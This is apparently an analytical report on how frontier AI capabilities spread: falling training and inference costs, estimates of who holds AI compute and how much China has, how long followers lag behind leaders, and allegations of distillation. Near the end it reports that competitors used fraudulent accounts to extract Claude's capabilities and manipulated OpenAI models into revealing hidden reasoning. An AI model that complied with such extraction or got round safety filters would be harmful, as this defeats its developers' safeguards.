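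A rate of 10× to 16× seems reasonable for a follower who can query stronger models and train on their outputs, and it gives a wait of about a year and a half. A follower without that access should expect a rate closer to 3× to 6×, or two to three years. Both forecasts assume that the decline continues through a 100-fold reduction. A model that costs only $5 million to train may be too small to sustain a 20-hour attack, whatever its benchmark scores. That budget also covers only the final training run, and research and staff would multiply it several times over.

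### The price of using a capability

The same formula works for inference if the analyst leaves out chip gains, because dollar prices for tokens already reflect them, along with better methods and thinner profit margins.

Token prices have fallen fastest. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rates of decline ranged from 9× to 900× depending on the performance level, according to the summary in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study. These rates overstate users' savings because newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens to do the same job.

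Gundlach and colleagues at MIT corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. They then estimated how the cost of a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they included all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

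To isolate the technical part, the study looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. After removing the gain from cheaper chips, it found that prices fell about 3× a year. The match with the 3× for training is a coincidence, since that figure measures the compute needed to train a model, while this one measures the compute needed to run it.

The cost of running the newest models rose by 3× to 18× a year over the same period. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. The price of reaching a given score fell by 31× a year for the highest band of scores, but only 1.7× for the lowest. A new capability is therefore likely to get cheaper faster than an old one.

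Later evidence on whole tasks is mixed. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Their estimate extends the earlier work on token prices to the cost of completing tasks across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu found a much slower decline in list prices between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows each model's own price fell only 7% a year. Zhu therefore fitted

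log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

in which the month effects trace the price of a constant level of capability. On this measure the price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. From January to July 2026 the index was flat.

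Much of the gap is because Zhu averaged over all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI followed the cheapest ones at each level. But even the lowest token price in Zhu's data, among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, fell only about 2.3× a year. The decline may really have slowed after 2024, but the performance levels differ too much between the studies to establish this.

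Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13× figure, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the data covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

The prices customers pay can change while list prices stay the same. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. The share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of the drop in the average price therefore probably came from customers choosing weaker models, which doesn't reduce costs for those who need the strongest.

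The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview cost about $700 per success on The Last Ones. That cost would fall to $70 in 11 months at a decline of 13× a year, in 1.4 years at 5×, and in four and a half years at Zhu's 1.7×. The faster rates fit better here because the capability is new and an attacker would look for the cheapest model that has it. At a given rate, any tenfold fall takes the same time, so an automated research project that costs $8.5 million in tokens would fall to $850,000 over the same periods.

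### Why cheaper AI has not meant less spending

A few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI argued in an essay that developers would need more chips, though many commentators had predicted they would need fewer. Better methods make a large run more attractive because they raise the performance that a developer can expect from it. Cheaper AI also replaces other inputs, above all human labour, so customers buy much more of it.

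If the price of a unit of AI work falls by a factor of f and use grows by a factor of f^e, total spending changes by a factor of f^(e − 1), so it rises only when e is greater than 1. A tenfold fall in price raises spending 3.2-fold if e is 1.5, but cuts it to about a third of its original level if e is 0.5.

People often call this rebound the Jevons paradox, after a pattern in energy use, but Epoch AI warns against relying on the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved drivers money. How much demand responds to efficiency differs from market to market, so estimating it for AI requires data on AI.

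The data so far supports the rebound. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold by early 2025, while methods kept improving. It has kept rising since, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs for frontier models grow 3.5× a year. We can't tell from this evidence what developers would have spent without the efficiency gains, and investors' enthusiasm for new products would have raised spending anyway.

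Spending on ordinary computing grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 while prices fell sharply, then shrank as a share of the economy even though computing kept getting cheaper. Most people who wanted a computer already had one. AI spending could level off in the same way if systems stopped gaining new abilities. Epoch AI thinks this is less likely because AI may replace workers in many industries, and wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware.

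An improvement's effect on rivalry depends on who benefits from it. Distillation mostly helps followers, but new architectures such as DeepSeek's also work at the largest scales, so the leaders can adopt them and move further ahead.

### How much compute new methods require

If algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, a government could slow it by limiting compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on past innovations. It catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then uses the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

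Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at a third of its peak could repeat them in about 34 hours, for under $70 at $2 an hour. Nine of the innovations needed negligible compute, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and their inventors only had to show that the code ran well on many chips.

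Barnett then asked which innovations would still have been possible under a limit on computing power. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

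Barnett's figures leave out a lot of compute. Papers report the experiments that worked, but researchers also use compute on experiments that fail and on later tests at full scale. He also excluded post-training and closed developers' unpublished methods. Researchers with less compute, though, would probably use it more carefully and might look for methods that suit small compute budgets.

Some methods help more when training uses more compute, so a cap on compute could also work by reducing the benefit of discoveries more than their number. A developer under a tight cap might still discover or read about the next Transformer, but would gain less from it than a rival who trains with a thousand times as much compute.

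Requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. Renting chips to perform those operations at a third of peak speed would cost about $1.7 million. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 could perform them in 17 days, so a cap would have to be tight enough to stop a company with that many chips from running its own experiments.

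## Counting who holds the compute

Developing a model like Mythos Preview from scratch would take research compute worth roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, that is enough to rent between 115,000 and 285,000 of them for a year. To identify who could develop such a model, an analyst has to find out who has that many chips or could rent them in competition with other buyers.

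Several parties can count the same chip. A data-centre company may own an Nvidia chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, while a Chinese developer has exclusive use of it. Nvidia counts the chip as a sale, the data-centre company as property, Malaysia as national capacity and the developer as computing power. All four counts are correct, but only the developer can currently use the chip to train a model.

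### Four counts

| What is counted | Question it answers | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | How much compute exists? | About 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| Chips owned | Who decides who can rent it? | Five US companies held 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Chips located in a country | Which government can inspect or seize it? | 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, for chips since 2022 |
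| Chips used by a developer | Who can train and run models with it? | Five US developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 |

Sales figures come mostly from company accounts. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue, allocates it to the different chips, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total of 20 million, higher than the 15 million Epoch AI had estimated earlier in the year. Not all of those chips were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

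The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI calculates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. A ranking by ownership would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely, since they rent their compute.

### What each developer uses

Epoch AI estimates the compute that each of the five largest developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

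| Developer | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best documented because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws in a server and adds up the chips' speeds. The result is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers cooling as well as computing equipment. If it does, the estimate falls to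 just over 1 million.

Spending gives a second route:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per hour × 8,760)

By the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute. At $1.95 an hour each, that paid for about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI a year later, close to the estimate based on power.

The power and spending figures for Anthropic in 2025 agree less well. Its capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI uses the power figure but allows for a larger error.

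It is hard to work out what share of Google's and Meta's chips goes to frontier AI. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. About half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, and some of the rest goes to recommending videos and selecting advertisements. OpenAI may therefore have had more compute for frontier work than Google DeepMind.

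Together, the five developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38% and 51% of what was running. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and many other uses. A developer with more money could rent some of that capacity, so it could assemble more compute for one large project than it currently uses.

The December 2025 table is already out of date. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Outside forecasts from May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would give each company roughly four times the computing power it had a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. The table needs updating before use, and the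 order of the developers may have changed.

### Where the chips are

Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, so they usually pass through customs on the way to a data centre. Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where the chips have ended up. The Chinese share of about 10% includes the chips that China makes itself.

Each shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records, so a mismatch can reveal hidden trade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled. A smuggler who declares the chips as something else in both countries would escape this check.

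Other counts give somewhat different shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the computing power in known large clusters in the United States and 15% in China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems, more than the 82% that Epoch AI places on their territory. At least part of the difference probably arises because American and Chinese companies also operate data centres in other countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres for advanced AI and more than 150 have none.

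Current spending suggests that the American share will not fall soon. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers would spend $764 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These figures are second-hand, but The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI* reports a similar total of up to $725 billion for the large American technology companies. Spending was growing by about 80% a year on both sides, so the ratio of more than seven to one would hardly change.

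Chinese developers also have less income to spend on renting chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

### Estimating China's stock

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the Chinese technology and policy outlet ChinaTalk, estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate adds up four sources: legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A colleague working separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same number. ChinaTalk still claims only that its answer is right to within a factor of ten.

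Rented chips made up more than a third of that total. Without them, China had at most about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. That is consistent with the customs-based share of about 10%. But Chinese developers could use about 14% of the world's compute, so treating the 10% as a measure of their access would underestimate it.

Counting chips overstates how much computing power China has legally imported. By ChinaTalk's figures, China legally bought almost 2 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, equal to about 460,000 H100s in computing power. Three-quarters of the chips were H20s, a model that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American rules, and these supplied less than half of the computing power. But measuring in H100-equivalents can understate how useful a chip is. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably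 better than an H100 for inference.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and about as much as SpaceXAI was using. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

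Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. Their central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. These are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about what investigators and reporters miss. Assuming the allegations are true, the total is 564,000 if they cover half of the trade and 2.8 million if they cover a tenth. Two large cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

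An earlier ChinaTalk estimate put smuggled compute at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is 47% higher, though it assumes only 23% more chips. The two estimates differ mostly in which chips they assume were smuggled.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are less powerful on average, so their combined computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is at most 6%. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 also exceeds all the AI compute that every maker had sold by the end of 2025.

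Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Half of the chips it plans for 2026 use a slower substitute. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI assumes that this supply will run out during the year. Chinese memory makers can supply enough memory for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei relied on them alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

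These percentages compare manufacturers' specifications, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably perform worse in training than the percentages suggest. They compare better in inference, where memory matters more. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the peak computing speed of Nvidia's B300 but half the memory bandwidth. At an assumed price of $20,000, half that of the B300, it offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar. China is therefore at less of a disadvantage in running many agents than in training a frontier model, though it still has far fewer chips.

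### Clusters large enough to train on

A large national stock of compute is of limited use for training if it is spread over many small sites. The final training run of Mythos Preview used an estimated 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Completing it in nine months at a third of peak speed would take between 13,000 and 130,000 H100-equivalents working together.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, falls within that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that in August 2026 it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, all from Huawei's own chips. If Huawei could link all the buildings and run the chips at a third of peak speed, they could perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in nine months. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which could do the same work in less than three weeks.

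Epoch AI used satellite images to work out when each building at Horinger began operating. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane stood over it and no water vapour was visible. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI added the building's computing power to the total. The estimate of how many chips are inside is less certain, because it depends on company disclosures and on how full the racks are. Epoch AI also gives a cost of $6.4 billion, but this matches the rate of $38 billion per gigawatt that it uses for a typical data centre, so it is probably not independent evidence of what Huawei paid.

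ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts Chinese compute as usable for frontier training only if it is in a cluster of more than 2,000 chips. In what ChinaTalk describes as illustrative numbers, rented chips made up about a fifth of all Chinese compute by November 2026, but a third of the compute in such clusters, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If all the rented chips were in large enough clusters, China had about 6 million H100-equivalents in total, of which 3.6 million were usable for frontier training and the other two-fifths were in clusters that were too small.

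Even a minimum cluster size of 2,000 chips is low. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster that size in about two months, but the same cluster would need 23 years for a run as large as Grok 4's. An analyst should set the minimum according to the training run in question and check whether one developer controls enough of the clusters to combine them.

### Electricity as a limit

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Heffernan ranks power supply among the areas where China is catching up fastest. American companies are looking for new sources of power. Semafor's *China’s green energy exports to US grow* reports that Chevron agreed to sell power to Microsoft for a large data centre in Texas, and that American imports of Chinese energy equipment were rising. Public opposition may also slow construction. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local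 data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

China has too few chips to make full use of its advantage in electricity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 890 across OpenAI's data centres. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei's entire chip output for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about 0.15% of China's average generation. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need at least 13 gigawatts, assuming each draws as much as a GB300.

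*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national AI capacity. In the model, a country can expand quickly on its strongest input until another becomes scarce, and some inputs take longer to build up than others. In the United States, power may become scarce before chips do. China's cheap and plentiful electricity would matter much more than it does now if the country gained access to many more chips, because it could install them quickly.

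### What middle powers can afford

A middle power that owned 115,000 to 285,000 H100-equivalents would have enough compute for a year of research at the level of Mythos Preview. A site with that much compute would need about 120 to 300 megawatts if it used efficient Nvidia chips, and would cost $4.6 billion to $11.5 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Britain, France or the United Arab Emirates could afford that. Matching all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would take about 1.3 gigawatts and $48 billion, not counting researchers' pay.

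The harder problem is timing. Horinger's buildings took about two years from the start of construction to full operation. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so it would rise between 4-fold and 12-fold over those two years. In 2028, the country would have enough compute to match the leaders of 2026. By then the same capability should cost far less to develop, and an open-weight model might already offer it.

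Several governments and companies have announced much larger sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. At today's cost, the plans in the Emirates and India would each require about $190 billion. The forecast projects 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031, which would cost about $800 billion. It warns that very large projects outside the United States and Europe may be more likely to fall through.

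Announced sites should therefore never go into the same total as running ones. Epoch AI calls its figure for the computing speed of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi a "very very rough guess". TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* is far off in giving South Korea 5.1 million H100-equivalents and China 400,000. That would give South Korea a quarter of all the AI compute ever sold, and over ten times as much as China. The ranking probably counts planned sites, because the 3 gigawatts of power it lists for South Korea equals the size of a single project on Europe 2031's list of announcements.

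Missing data can distort the comparison too. The Federal Reserve (2026) leaves China out of a chart of clusters planned through 2030 because too little information is available. Readers could mistake this omission for evidence that China plans no new clusters. The Federal Reserve also treats its figures for existing Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

A government does not always control the computing sites on its own soil. Epoch AI reports that about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support to further their national interests, but that companies seem to own most of these projects. The Abu Dhabi campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42, an Emirati company, will build the campus and operate it with American partners, and Epoch AI's data entry names OpenAI. The Emirates would gain some influence over the site, but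 OpenAI might use most of the chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that middle powers can control how they run AI models but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that these countries run open-weight models at home, share capacity with neighbours and negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models. Access became a pressing concern in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo partly because the United States could switch off GPS in a crisis.

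For most middle powers, chips for inference are the better first purchase. At Nvidia's best-case figure of 61,000 agents per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site costing about $380 million could run about 600,000 agents on an efficient open-weight model. Even a tenth of that number would be a substantial resource for defending national networks. The site would also remain useful when a better open-weight model appeared, whereas a model the country had trained itself would soon fall behind.

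## Estimating how soon followers arrive

A country or company that cannot afford to develop a frontier model today can wait for the cost to fall. A follower's lag is the time between when any model first reaches a capability and when the follower's own model does. An analyst can calculate the lag from the gap in compute or measure it from test results. The two methods often give different results, mostly because followers also copy leaders.

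### Why capabilities spread while leads persist

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the access effect lowers the budget needed to reach a given capability over time, while the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Access can widen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares in the improvements, and that developers use only the AI models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. The leaders' budgets have grown faster than most, and they keep their best methods secret. Both lengthen the lag, but followers can shorten it by querying, downloading or stealing other developers' models.

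### Calculating the lag

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. When the leader reaches a capability that needs effective compute C, the follower has C ÷ R. After t years it has (C ÷ R) × g^t, which equals C when

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

With a ratio of 16 and yearly growth of 15×, the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 15, or 2.77 ÷ 2.71, which is about 12 months. On a constant budget, the 15× comes from tenfold algorithmic progress and chips that give 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year.

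| Yearly growth of the follower's effective compute | Lag at a 4× ratio | Lag at 16× | Lag at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× (methods improve 3× a year) | 11 months | 22 months | 37 months |
| 15× (methods improve 10× a year) | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 52× (as above, and the budget grows 3.5× a year) | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so even a very large advantage in compute gives the leader limited time. At 15× growth, increasing the leader's compute from 16 to 100 times the follower's adds only eight months. The last row covers a follower whose budget grows as fast as the leader's. The ratio between them never changes, but the follower still arrives sooner because its rapid growth brings it to the required compute in less time.

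Catch-up rates already include the effect of copying, because they come from followers who were learning from other people's models. An analyst who uses one of these rates for g should not also shrink R to allow for distillation, because that would count copying twice.

### What the measurements show

Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones on the same index by about three months in an October 2025 estimate and by four in a May 2026 estimate.

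The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so open-weight models did not overtake Chinese ones. The seven-month average goes back to 2023, while the four-month figure covers only the first months of 2026.

Results for cyber capabilities are less consistent. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) lists as 4.3 months older. On cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. CAISI, the US center that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber, but closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capabilities.

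| Follower | Capability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, since 2023 | General (ECI) | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

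Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in cyber than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite for GLM-5.2. Differences of two or three months may come from the choice of tests, so the table doesn't establish a trend in either direction.

Part of the variation comes from timing, because scores rise only when companies release better models. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145.3 on the ECI, above the version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier and below OpenAI's o3, which was three months old. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, still between the same two American models, which were by then about eight months old. The measured lag had doubled because no Chinese developer had released a model that scored much higher, and one strong release could have shortened it again immediately.

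All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, from a follower's newest model to the date when the leaders were at the same level. A government preparing for the spread of a new capability needs the forward-looking lag, from the leader's newest model to the date when followers will match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3's provisional ECI score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But the trend in Chinese models would not reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The forward-looking lag is longer because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend. If followers also make an unexpected jump, they will catch up sooner than forecast.

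Release dates also hide some of the leader's advantage. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so a comparison of public models during those weeks would have missed the company's lead.

### Why Kimi K3 looked level on some tests

Kimi K3 looked like a frontier model in the week of its release. It ranked first in WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two web pages built by different models. scaling01 estimated that it was only about a month and a half behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index.

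Arena votes measure which answer people prefer on requests that both models can usually handle, so they miss many differences in capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. A follower can match the leader in these votes once it is good enough at ordinary work, even if the leader can solve problems that the follower can't.

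A related limitation of the Artificial Analysis index is that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and it doesn't adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. The ECI does adjust for difficulty, which is one reason it shows a larger gap. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The gap was widest in cyber. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%. The American models reached the test's highest level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

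The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this pattern. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but little about exploits. This is plausible, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall, which doesn't fit the explanation. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber, or tuned its model for popular benchmarks.

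Arena results are a reasonable guide to which model will win customers. For estimating how soon followers will reach a strategic capability, the harder test should take precedence over arena results, provided it measures that capability.

### The advantages of going second

A follower already knows that a capability can be achieved. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. When OpenAI showed that a model could be trained to reason at length, other developers knew where to put their effort. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

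Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If efficiency grows 15× a year, a tenfold ratio should mean a lag of ten months. DeepSeek caught up in four months, but efficiency would have had to grow a thousandfold a year for waiting alone to achieve that. DeepSeek instead worked out a single, very productive method early, when applying it still took little compute. R1 is therefore a poor precedent for capabilities that depend mainly on scale.

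Followers can sometimes reproduce a result from published research even when its developer holds back important details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also bring knowledge to followers when they leave leading companies. But researchers move from followers to leaders too, and the richest companies can usually pay more. Leaders can also learn from the papers and open-weight models that followers publish.

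A follower that copies an idea still has to train a model. If the final run takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance, even if the follower understood the method on the first day. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need.

Followers don't always need a new base model, though. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and attributed every gain to further post-training of the same base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is also the stage where a stronger model's outputs are most useful.

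Epoch AI's evidence is patchy, but it weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. The savings can be far larger on a narrow benchmark, and they shrink when the student model is small. On one set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

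The formula converts such a saving into a shorter lag. If the leader has 16 times as much compute and distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the remaining ratio is four, and the lag at 15× annual growth falls from 12 months to six. This assumes that the 15× growth rate does not already include gains from copying. At a 16-fold ratio, a fourfold saving halves the lag whatever the growth rate.

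Stealing the weights removes almost all of the lag. How long a theft takes depends on the leader's security, which the formula leaves out. An analyst should treat theft as a separate scenario rather than average it into a forecast.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is legitimate and that developers commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objected to competitors distilling Claude in violation of its terms.

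OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said the operators had manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the activity began on 1 July and rose to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI eventually found a network of over 15,000 users and traced a core part of it to people linked to Moonshot.

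IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for models they released in October. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm this. The article also notes that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

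The US government has sided with the American companies. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

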